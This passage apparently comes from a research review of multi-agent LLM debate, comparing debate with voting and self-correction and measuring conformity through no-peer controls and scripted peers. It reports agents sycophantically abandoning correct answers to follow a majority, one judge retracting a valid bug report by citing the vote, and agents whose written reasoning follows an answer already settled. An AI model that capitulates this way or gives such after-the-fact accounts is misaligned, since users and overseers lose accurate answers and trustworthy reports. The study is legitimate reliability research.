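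*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) later made a larger comparison, testing five debate methods on nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each debate method used about six model calls per question. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a direct answer from one agent in 34 of 45 comparisons, much as earlier studies had found.

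The results changed when Zhang and colleagues told the single agent to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Each debate method significantly outperformed this single agent in at most a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 65% with a direct answer, 75% with Du and colleagues' debate procedure, 81% with chain-of-thought, and 82% with a vote among chain-of-thought answers.

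Debate did better on mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% with Du and colleagues' procedure, 74.0% with a vote and 72.9% with chain-of-thought. But adding agents or rounds seldom changed the overall result, and self-consistency generally used extra tokens more effectively.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones. Three of the methods did both often, while the other two, including Du and colleagues' procedure, did both less often. By the earlier definitions, the more receptive methods were less resistant.

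One of their transcripts shows that agents can change their answers with little regard for reasons. Three agents, running GPT-4o-mini or a similar model, had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, although none had found a mistake. The two in the majority moved to "laughter" to align with the dissenter, and the dissenter moved to "pleasure" to align with them, so the majority answer changed to "laughter".

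### Debate against a vote by the same agents

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting more directly. Five agents answered each question and then debated it, and the baseline was a vote on their first answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | Best debate | Debate after five rounds, all agents reading one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
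| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 67.6% |

The vote used five calls per question, while the best debates, with two rounds after the initial answers, used fifteen. Debates in which a central agent combined everyone's answers did worst. With Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 57% to 61%, below a single agent.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap comes entirely from mathematics. The vote scored 99% on arithmetic and 94% on grade-school problems, while two rounds of debate scored 76% and 89%. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with the vote even on those five. The evidence against debate is strong for arithmetic that a vote already gets right, and weaker elsewhere.

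Choi and colleagues ran a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B. On the grade-school problems, voting scored 94.3% and debate in which all agents read one another's responses scored about 94%, so debate made almost no difference to the larger model's accuracy.

### Falling accuracy over successive rounds

Wynn and colleagues used the same kind of baseline to study mixed groups. In each group, three agents answered, voted, debated for two rounds and voted again. The groups were ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests (commonsense questions, MMLU and grade-school mathematics), and the researchers repeated this five times.

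Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on commonsense questions. It fell even in some groups where the stronger model had the majority. Llama-3.1-8B alone was far more accurate than Mistral-7B alone, but a group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent dropped from 58% to 50% on commonsense questions, from 52% to 44% on MMLU and from 83% to 76% on mathematics. Two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent also lost accuracy on all three tests, but by at most 2.2 points, which was within the margin of error. The evidence that a weak agent can reduce the accuracy of a strong majority therefore comes mainly from the Llama groups.

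Individual agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent with the right answer was most likely to abandon it when no peer shared it. Agents that kept a correct answer in the first debate round were less likely to abandon it in the second.

Yao and colleagues tested larger models, Qwen3-32B with its extended reasoning switched off and Llama 3.3-70B, over five rounds of debate. They looked at debates in which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. The disagreement collapse rate is the share of these debates that do not end with every agent right. The negative agreement rate is meant to measure how often an individual agent gives up a correct answer during a disagreement.

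On commonsense questions, the collapse rate was 82% between two copies of Qwen3-32B and 86% between two copies of Llama 3.3-70B. If one of two disagreeing agents was right and they chose an answer by coin toss, the rate would be 50%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the collapse rate also counts debates that end in disagreement. Still, these pairs were poor at recognizing which agent was right. Both pairs also scored below a single agent, at 83.6% against 85.5% for Qwen3-32B and 83.7% against 85.0% for Llama 3.3-70B.

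Groups of three did better. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, three Qwen3-32B agents reached 72.1%, compared with 66.5% for one, and their collapse rate was only 32%. But Yao and colleagues did not report how accurate a vote on the initial answers would have been. A majority vote can correct one agent's mistake in a group of three but not in a pair, so voting may account for much of this gain.

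The researchers had GPT-5-mini score each agent's sycophancy from 0 to 100. Agents with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often (a correlation of 0.90). Part of this correlation probably comes from the scoring instructions, which define sycophancy as changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning. A change of answer can therefore raise both measures.

Yao and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions in eight steps, from a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first to a "peacemaker" that tries to please. Groups of peacemakers did worst, and the best groups often combined the two types. But the effect was small. Two Qwen3-32B agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on commonsense questions across all 45 combinations, and even the best combination scored below a single agent.

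### Revising with and without peers

Bertalanič and Fortuna's *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gave ten identical agents two chances to revise under three conditions, to separate the effect of a second attempt from that of peers' advice. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In the self-correction condition, a no-peer control, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, each agent read solutions to unrelated problems. All the groups then voted.

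The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school math problems with larger and more unusual numbers substituted in, and from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Test and model | One agent, no revision | Self-correction | Unrelated solutions | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
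| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in every row, although the differences for Llama-3.1-8B were not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, debate used 18,240 tokens per problem and self-correction used 5,396. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on that test was more than twice as high with debate as in the first column, but this doesn't show that debate caused the gain, because the agents did at least as well without seeing one another.

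The result for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard is the most reliable because it used 1,017 problems, while the other rows used 100 each. Ministral-3-8B's collapse on GSM-Hard deserves little weight because agents had only 350 tokens for each answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that peers' messages made this model write longer responses and run out of tokens before giving a usable answer.

They also report that groups discarded correct answers. After debate on the MMLU questions, at least one of the ten Llama-3.1-8B agents had the right answer 69% of the time, but the vote was right only 45% of the time. The 24-point gap overstates how much knowledge was lost, because an agent can be right by chance. With four options per question, ten agents guessing independently would include a correct answer about 94% of the time.

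Reading fewer peers did not rescue debate. With only two peers per agent instead of nine, Qwen2.5-7B still never beat self-correction on either test.

### Voting or consensus after a discussion

According to *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, full exchange followed by a vote became the standard design by convention, without systematic comparison of the alternatives.

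Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven ways of ending a discussion among three agents with different expert roles. Under the three consensus rules, discussion stopped once more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed on a solution. Under the four voting rules, the agents usually voted after three rounds of discussion. The main results are for Llama 3 8B.

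Consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on knowledge questions, but voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on reasoning questions. The gap on reasoning questions varied widely between tasks. On murder mysteries, voting scored 55%, while consensus scored 28%, about the same as a single agent thinking step by step. On reading comprehension, voting scored 57% and consensus 44%. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, their scores were almost identical.

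Groups under a consensus rule stopped after 1.4 rounds on average, which left agents little time to find errors. Agents were also too agreeable under a voting rule that let them approve as many answers as they liked. They often approved all of them, and 59% of these discussions ended without a decision.

The agents talked before they voted, so these results can't show whether talking helped. Other parts of the study suggest that working independently helped. On StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds before the vote and to rise slightly with more agents. Performance improved by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted an answer before seeing anyone else's, and by up to 7.4% with a procedure that also restricted communication between agents.

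### When debate does help

Mixing different models is the most common suggestion for improving debate, since different models are less likely to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tried it by drawing each message at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. With Du and colleagues' procedure, the mixture averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini debating itself and 69.9% for Llama. The mixture did especially well on questions that only one of the models could solve.

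The mixture also beat chain-of-thought by 5.8%, but that baseline is the average of the two models. GPT-4o-mini alone with chain-of-thought averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks, slightly more than the mixed debate. Similarly, in Wynn and colleagues' tests, a group with one agent from each of three models improved from 58% to 63% on MMLU by debating, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 83%. Mixed debate can bring weaker models closer to a stronger one, but someone who knows which model is stronger may get better answers by asking it directly.

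Giving agents expert roles may help debate a little. When Choi and colleagues assigned Qwen2.5-7B agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84% on professional medicine and voting scored 82%. On grade-school mathematics, where the roles included lawyer and economist, voting scored 94% and debate scored 80% after two rounds.

The largest gains come from a task in which agents can check one another's claims. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which agents work out each character's role from what the characters say. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either.

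In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is telling the truth. Violet's statement is true exactly when Rachel's is, so Olivia's statement is false and she cannot be a knight. An agent that had called Olivia a knight could verify this objection without trusting whoever raised it.

Each agent first proposed a full solution. The agents then discussed the characters one at a time and could revise each role after the arguments. At the end, they voted on each character separately. The default team was GPT-5-nano, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

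| Characters in the puzzle | Group vote before debate | Group vote after debate | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% | 35% | 77% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% | 27% | 56% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% | 23% | 45% |

The group's score rose by 33 to 52 points, but its low starting score exaggerates the gains. Voting on each character separately can combine roles from different solutions into one that makes no sense, which may be why the initial vote did worse than the average agent. GPT-5, which is stronger than any of the debaters, also broke ties. The average agent's score is a better measure of the improvement, and it still roughly doubled.

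It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the agents' interaction. With four characters, each agent wrote about ten messages, so the full debate took about 30 calls, compared with three for the initial vote. Wu and colleagues did not run a control in which an agent went through the characters again by itself. Revision without peers more than doubled Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM-Hard, so it could explain much of the improvement here too.

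The strength of the models mattered more than the format. Teams of strong models did best, and neither a second pass through the characters nor visible confidence scores made a significant difference. Debates also went better when the agents began without a clear majority.

Wrong majorities were hard to overturn even though the claims were checkable. Among agents that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer 34% of the time, GPT-5-mini 30%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the default team, only 4%. Agents that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time.

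This suggests that stronger models depend less on their peers, but a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna seems to suggest the opposite. Qwen2.5-32B agents gave their peers' most common answer 95% of the time, more than any of the smaller models did. But stronger models are also right more often, and when they are, the most common answer is often the correct one.

The most capable debaters in these accuracy tests were Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of GPT-5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect conformity to persist in larger models, but they leave testing GPT-5-class models and models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, to future work.

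## Experiments that separate peer influence from second thoughts

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, agents gained as much from answering again alone as from reading one another's work. That result concerns the group's final score, which can stay the same while individual agents change their answers for different reasons. In 2026, three research groups used a no-peer control to find out how many answer changes would have happened without peers, and what the peers' answers and arguments contributed to the rest.

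### Answering again without peers

A no-peer control serves the same purpose as a placebo, and the simplest way to use it is to subtract its rate of changed answers from the rate with peers. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers in the control, 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. By this estimate, peers account for 10 to 14 percentage points.

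Subtracting the control's rate of changed answers can mislead, because peers can also prevent changes. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers in the control but only 48% after seeing its peers' answers. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers' answers steadied a model that is unstable when told to reconsider. Subtraction would put peer influence at minus 26 points, even though some of these agents did adopt a peer's answer. Following the same agent through the parallel runs avoids this problem.

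How often a model changes its answer in the control also depends on the wording of the prompt. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt asked it to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when the prompt said "reconsider". Using the mild wording in the control and the strong one in the debate would therefore make an effect of wording look like peer influence. Hao and colleagues use the same sentence in all their conditions.

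A single control run can't show whether peers changed a particular agent's answer, because the agent might have answered differently on another run. Three identical first-round calls to GPT-4o, at the temperature setting meant to remove randomness, gave different answers in 22% of pairwise comparisons. Suppose an agent has two likely answers and switches half the time regardless of what it reads. It has a one-in-four chance of keeping its answer in the control and changing it in the run with peers. If its new answer matches a peer's, it counts as a case of strict conformity. Conversely, an agent that would have yielded to its peers isn't counted if it happens to change its answer in the control. Running the control several times per agent would reduce both errors.

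### Five copies of GPT-4o

Hao and colleagues put 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro to five GPT-4o agents. The agents disagreed on 1,048 of them, and 1,040 had complete records, which gives 5,200 cases of one agent facing one question. The cases divide as follows:

- In 1,923 cases the agent changed its answer in the no-peer control.
- In 960 it showed strict conformity, adopting a peer's bare answer. These make up 29.3% of the 3,277 cases that survived the control.
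- In 487 it adopted a peer's answer only when it also saw the reasoning.
- In 1,687 it never changed, and the other 143 fit none of these patterns.

In the run with bare answers, agents changed their answers 2,436 times. More than half of those agents also changed their answers in the control, where they saw no peers. Without the control, all 2,436 changes might have been attributed to conformity.

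Strict conformity did slightly more good than harm, producing 349 beneficial adoptions, 295 harmful ones and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. But these totals depend on which answers the agents' peers gave. Of the agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it in the control, about half had no peer with the right one, so copying could not have corrected them. A fairer comparison leaves those agents out and groups the rest by how many of their four peers shared their answer.

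| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer: bare answers | The same, with reasoning | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer: bare answers | The same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| 1 | 42% | 61% | 48% | 73% |
| 2 | 22% | 25% | 34% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 19% | 15% |

When an agent had some support, it was more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one, so the agents were not responding only to how many others held each answer. The top row shows correct agents with no allies, which are the ones debate most needs to protect. There were only 98 of these agents, and all had already kept their answer once when asked to reconsider. Even so, 68% abandoned it after seeing only the other agents' answers, and 96% did so when they also read the reasoning.

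One correct peer out of four did little to correct agents that were wrong. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues took 250 agents with wrong answers and chose the four peer answers each agent saw. When none of the peers was right, 6% of the agents ended up right. This rose to 14% with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three.

These individual changes made little difference to the group's accuracy. On the disputed questions, the average agent was right 37% of the time at first, 42% after the no-peer control and 46% after reading its peers' reasoning. Yet the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, up from 76.22% before any revision. Compared with the control, debate corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy can rise without improving the vote because a wrong agent may join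 a majority that was already correct.

The size of the effect differed in replications with two other models. Among the answers that survived the control, about 22% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 39% of Qwen3-Plus's met the test for strict conformity. In both models, harmful and beneficial adoptions were almost equally common.

Hao and colleagues then tried to prevent the harmful adoptions by instructing agents to change an answer only for a concrete reason, not merely because other agents had chosen differently. They first gave this instruction to agents that had started with the right answer, kept it in the control and seemed most likely to yield. Accuracy in this group rose from 43% to 57%. But selecting these agents required an answer key, and anything that discourages change will help agents that start out right.

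In a more realistic test, they selected agents using only information available at round 0, such as the agent's confidence and how the group had voted. Given one agent that went on to adopt a peer's answer and one that didn't, predictions from this information ranked the two correctly 80% of the time. The figure was 66% for harmful adoption, and guessing would give 50%. Among the fifth of agents predicted most likely to adopt, the instruction cut harmful adoption by 1.4 points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no clear change in accuracy. Researchers have measured this trade-off between resistance and receptivity in many more models, using scripted peers.

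### Seven judges of computer code

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) studied agreement in a mixed panel of seven models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-max, GLM-5-Turbo, Kimi-K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.6. They judged whether 600 short programs written by other models were correct. Running each program on a full set of tests showed whether it worked. The judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three later rounds, they saw the six other verdicts, each with up to 400 characters of reasoning, and voted again.

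The main results cover the 291 programs for which all seven judges gave a usable verdict in every round. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first round of debate and reached 99.3% by the third, while the accuracy of the majority verdict went from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the panel was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. Afterwards it was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous.

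One judge correctly found a bug, then withdrew its objection, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". It cited the vote rather than the code, so this is about as clear a case of capitulation as one could find in a transcript.

To find out what drove the convergence, Shu reran the first round of debate with different parts removed or replaced. In one version, the judges took a second careful look without seeing any peer responses. In another, they saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasoning. In a third, they saw random verdicts with stock justifications unrelated to the program. All versions produced usable results for 280 programs.

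| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts out of 280 | Share of the rise in full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first vote) | 121 (43%) | – |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 219 (78%) | 69% |
| No peers, only a request for a second look | 234 (84%) | 80% |
| Real verdicts without reasoning | 251 (90%) | 92% |
| Real verdicts with reasoning (full debate) | 263 (94%) | 100% |

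Most of the agreement formed without any contact between the judges. This can happen because, on a yes-or-no question, a judge that corrects a mistake will often switch to the verdict that most of the others had already reached. Seeing the others' real verdicts added 6 percentage points to the effect of a second look, and seeing their reasoning added another 4.

The percentages in the last column are shares of the rise, so they don't show that peers caused only a fifth of the changes. Judges changed 10% to 12% of their verdicts in every version, so peers may have had more effect on which verdicts changed than on how many did. As evidence, Shu reports that 96% of the changes in the real debate went towards the majority the judge had seen. With random verdicts, 90% still did, and Shu concludes that judges follow whatever majority they see.

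The random verdicts are weaker evidence than this suggests. Each one had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match how often the judges really gave that verdict. Among six such verdicts, "correct" has a majority about 92% of the time and "incorrect" about 1%, and the rest are ties. Nearly every judge therefore saw a majority for "correct", and most of the programs were in fact correct. A judge that had wrongly rejected a correct program and then changed its mind on reflection would appear to be following the random majority. A cleaner test would show half of the judges a majority for "incorrect".

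GLM-5-Turbo changed under 1% of its verdicts after reading its peers, while GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed about a quarter of theirs. The ranking of judges by how often they changed verdicts stayed almost the same when the peers' verdicts were random, which suggests that readiness to change depends largely on the model.

### Missing answers

The sample of 291 programs is easier than the original 600. Shu had to drop a program as soon as any judge's response contained no readable verdict, and this happened far more often with disputed programs. The judges had split four to three on 31% of the 277 programs lost in the first round of debate, compared with 4% of those that remained. The panel had been right about 71% of the lost programs and 92% of the others.

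Shu compares votes on the same programs throughout. Comparing the first votes on all 600 programs, which were unanimous for 25% of them, with later votes on only the programs that remained would overstate the rise in unanimity by about 13 points. We don't know how the debates on the missing programs would have gone. Doubao-Seed-1.6 contributed to the loss of 256 of the 277 missing programs. Without it, the other six judges showed the same pattern, with unanimity rising from 55% to 95% in one round.

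The same problem can make debate seem more accurate than it is. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), agents failed to give a readable answer most often in round 0. Counting those failures as errors lowered the initial vote's score and gave debate an advantage of about three points. When the researchers kept only questions with readable answers throughout, the advantage shrank to about one point.

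### Checking answers before the debate

The loss of visible dissent matters if someone plans to check the panel's work. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and used the result as a vote in place of one judge's. Replacing one vote can reverse a verdict only if the judges are split four to three, so the test result cannot overturn a five-to-two majority.

Replacing each of the seven judges in turn on 291 programs gives 2,037 possible substitutions. Before the debate, 8 of them changed the panel's verdict, each time from wrong to right. After one round of debate, none did. A checker that could overrule the panel would not face this limit, but it would need a way to identify suspect verdicts. Dissent in the first vote helps identify them. Across all 600 programs, that vote was right 65% of the time when the judges split four to three and 86% of the time otherwise. After three rounds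 of debate, the vote no longer helps identify suspect verdicts.

Shu therefore argues that outside checks should come before the judges read one another's views or reconsider their own. In a simple trial, a rule that let the test result overrule only closely split panels improved accuracy when applied before the debate, and every change it made was correct. After the debate, there were no closely split panels for it to overrule. A rule that could overrule any panel after the debate did more harm than good, with only a third of its changes correct. Shu suggests that the loss of dissent is one reason intervening after a debate is hard. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty with a trained gate for overturning majorities.

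The direct evidence is thin. The 8 successful substitutions involve just two programs, each with four majority judges to replace. On the 98 four-to-three splits in the full set, substitution raised accuracy by 5.8 points, but the margin of error includes zero. The practical advice also doesn't require banning early debate, because a system that stores the agents' first votes can still use them after the debate to choose what to check. The order matters most when checks are expensive, as with human review. When a computer can test every program at almost no cost, there is little need to guess which verdicts are suspect.

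### Answers that precede the reasoning

Batra and colleagues studied the point at which models change their answers. They ran debates among three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B) on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety, and matched each debate with a control without peers.

They selected responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted all of the agent's written reasoning, and made the model answer immediately. They then checked whether its most probable choice was already the new answer.

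| Model | New answer already in place: after reading peers | New answer already in place: no-peer control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half or more of the changes in debate were thus recoverable before the agent had written any explanation. In these cases the explanation can't have produced the new answer, although it reads as if it did. This strengthens the doubts that the phantom research on Lozano-Perez raised about agents' accounts of themselves.

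We would expect early settlement from both capitulation and quick persuasion, so it doesn't show that the agents gave way without a reason. An agent in the debate has just read its peers' working and may accept a sound argument while reading it. An agent in the control has nothing new to read, so a change has to come mostly from what it writes next.

Two further tests with Qwen3.5-9B replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. Neutral filler left the gap between debate and control intact, at 47 points. Reasoning about an unrelated question cut the gap to under 5 points, mainly by raising the control figure from 22% to 48%, while the debate figure fell only from 65% to 53%. It is unclear why irrelevant reasoning should make the control's eventual answers easier to recover.

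### Who is speaking

Batra and colleagues also varied how they described a message's author. They measured influence by how much a message shifted the model's odds of choosing the peer's answer over its old one, on a logarithmic scale where a shift of 0.7 doubles the odds and 1.1 triples them.

Describing a peer as a tenured professor rather than an ordinary member of the public moved the odds by 0.08 in Qwen3.5-9B, 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.79 in Gemma-4-E4B. Changing the peer's stated track record on similar questions from poor to strong had a larger effect in all three models (0.56, 0.88 and 1.91, respectively). A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Giving more weight to track record than to title is sensible, and by the logic of Zhu and colleagues' confidence weights it could help a debate if the records are true. The records in this experiment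 were invented, so a false record would have had the same effect.

Agents gave extra weight to text labelled as their own. When the researchers swapped the labels so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's previous response, the odds moved towards that text by 0.75 to 1.30. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. This bias limits capitulation, but it protects wrong answers as much as right ones.

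Hu and Qu's results, from models of similar size, show that the text itself has a large effect, which speaker labels can raise or lower. Models abandoned 67% of their correct answers when a wrong answer was repeated with no speaker, 57% when it was attributed to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, and 79% when it was attributed to a panel of expert professors. When the repeated answer was right, the expert label raised corrections from 63% to 78%. These results are compatible with the small effect of status that Batra and colleagues found, because Hu and Qu's professors had no stated track record and a model may take the title as a sign of one.

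### Three agents, one effective voter

Three rounds of debate in Batra and colleagues' study improved on the initial majority vote by 1.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by an uncertain 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The vote took three model calls and the debate took twelve. Wrong unanimity rose by more than these gains. Compared with the control, it was 3.1 points higher after debate for Qwen3.5-9B (9.8% against 6.6%), 3.6 points higher for Gemma-4-E4B, and 7.4 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B (19.2% against 11.8%).

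When three agents began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen3.5-9B agents ended unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate and 54% in the control.

The number of effective independent voters expresses how much such agreement is worth, and Liu and colleagues' formula for it follows from a short calculation. Score each agent 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose each score has variance *σ*² and each pair of scores has correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average of three scores is the sum of three variances and six covariances, divided by nine:

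(3*σ*² + 6*ρσ*²) / 9 = *σ*²(1 + 2*ρ*) / 3.

The average of *n* independent scores has variance *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*).

Three agents are equivalent to three independent voters if their correlation *ρ* is 0 and to one if *ρ* is 1. A correlation of only 0.25 reduces them to the equivalent of two.

Batra and colleagues ran longer debates on 600 questions and analysed those on which the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 independent voters for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B and 1.07 for Llama-3.1-8B, which corresponds to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between agents. In the no-peer control, they were equivalent to 2.10 independent voters for Qwen, 1.77 for Gemma and 1.70 for Llama.

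A value near one can occur even when a discussion works well. Suppose three people pool their evidence, discuss it and agree on the right answer to 95 questions out of 100. They too are always right or wrong together, so the formula counts them as one voter, though that voter is far more accurate than any of them was before. The measure shows only that the second and third matching answers add nothing to the first. Accuracy shows whether the discussion improved that answer, and here it rose by about a point.

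Language models have little independence from one another even before they debate, and debate removes what is left. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges. The panel agreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 72% of the items, no better than its best member. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

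### How much second thoughts explain

The studies differ on how far agents converge on their own. In Shu's panel, a second look without peers produced 80% of the rise in unanimity seen after debate. Of the programs that had divided the judges, at least 71% got a unanimous verdict after the second look and at least 89% after debate. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round runs, about 36% of initially disputed questions ended in unanimity without peers, compared with 94% to 99% with them.

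Differences in set-up may partly explain this. Shu's judges chose between two verdicts at temperature 0, whereas Batra and colleagues' agents answered at temperature 1 and often had more than two options. Agents that keep sampling answers at random will disagree at any given moment, even if they all favour the same answer. Shu's sample had also lost many of its hardest cases.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests fall between the two. On their harder mathematics questions, 73% of Qwen2.5-7B agents gave the most common answer after revising alone and 84% after debate. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 47% and 68%. For Ministral-3-8B the figure was lower after debate (42%) than after revising alone (55%), in the runs where longer messages had made it run out of space. Each new setting needs its own no-peer control, because the share of agreement explained by revising alone can't be carried over from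 another setting. Fadel et al. (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, use the same kind of solo run for questions with no checkable answer.

### How much peers' reasoning matters

The studies also seem to disagree about how much peers' reasoning matters. Shu found that adding reasoning to the peers' verdicts raised unanimity by only 4 points, while Batra and colleagues found that reasoning accounted for most of a message's influence. In Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's bare answer moved the odds by 0.59, and its reasoning without the final answer line moved them by 1.31, which is 69% of the combined effect. Reasoning's share was 60% in Gemma-4-E4B, and 66% in Llama-3.1-8B on questions about values.

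The findings conflict partly because they use different measures. The odds can shift even if the agent keeps its answer, whereas unanimity changes only when the last dissenter changes its answer. Unanimity also had little room to increase, since Shu's judges disagreed about only 29 of the 280 programs when they saw verdicts alone. Adding reasoning reduced that number to 17, which is a small change relative to all 280 programs but a large one relative to the 29.

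The number of peers probably also matters. Shu's judges saw six verdicts with short excerpts of reasoning, while Batra and colleagues' agents saw full responses from at most two peers. Six matching verdicts can be persuasive because there are so many of them, while the influence of one or two depends more on the argument. Hao and colleagues' table doesn't fully fit this explanation, since reasoning made the most difference to agents with little or no support. No one has yet varied both the number of peers and the length of their reasoning in the same experiment.

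Batra and colleagues' figure may also be too high. They removed the line that states the final answer, but a worked solution usually contains the answer elsewhere too. Some of the effect they attribute to reasoning could come from reading the answer again, which Hu and Qu showed has a large effect in small models.

Hao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an argument's content from the effect of its mere presence. They had a single scripted peer give a wrong answer in one of four forms and recorded how often each model adopted it. The rates are far higher than in an ordinary debate because they chose 500 cases on which GPT-4o had seemed susceptible, and told every model that its own earlier answer had been the right one.

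| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| The answer and generic text that explains nothing | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to yield and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely, but had no effect on Qwen3-Plus. Its effect on GPT-4o almost disappeared in other versions of the test. All three models were more likely to yield to a specific argument than to generic text, although the specific argument was also longer. So these models respond to an argument's content, which the counting rule of Choi and colleagues leaves out.

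Agents can respond to arguments without judging them well. In the main GPT-4o experiment, 487 agents changed their answers only after seeing reasoning. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong, so reasoning moved them away from the truth about as often as towards it. Better arguments from peers might improve that result. A structured critique format still has to do more than get agents to give reasons, because an agent can be wrong to accept a reason even when it is specific and relevant.

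## Experiments with scripted peers: what makes a model yield, and what resistance costs

In their last test, Hao and colleagues wrote the single peer's message, so they could change one part and keep the rest the same. Other experiments script a whole group. A model answers a question alone, then answers it again with a prompt that attributes answers to several other participants, much as Asch's student heard answers from seven actors.

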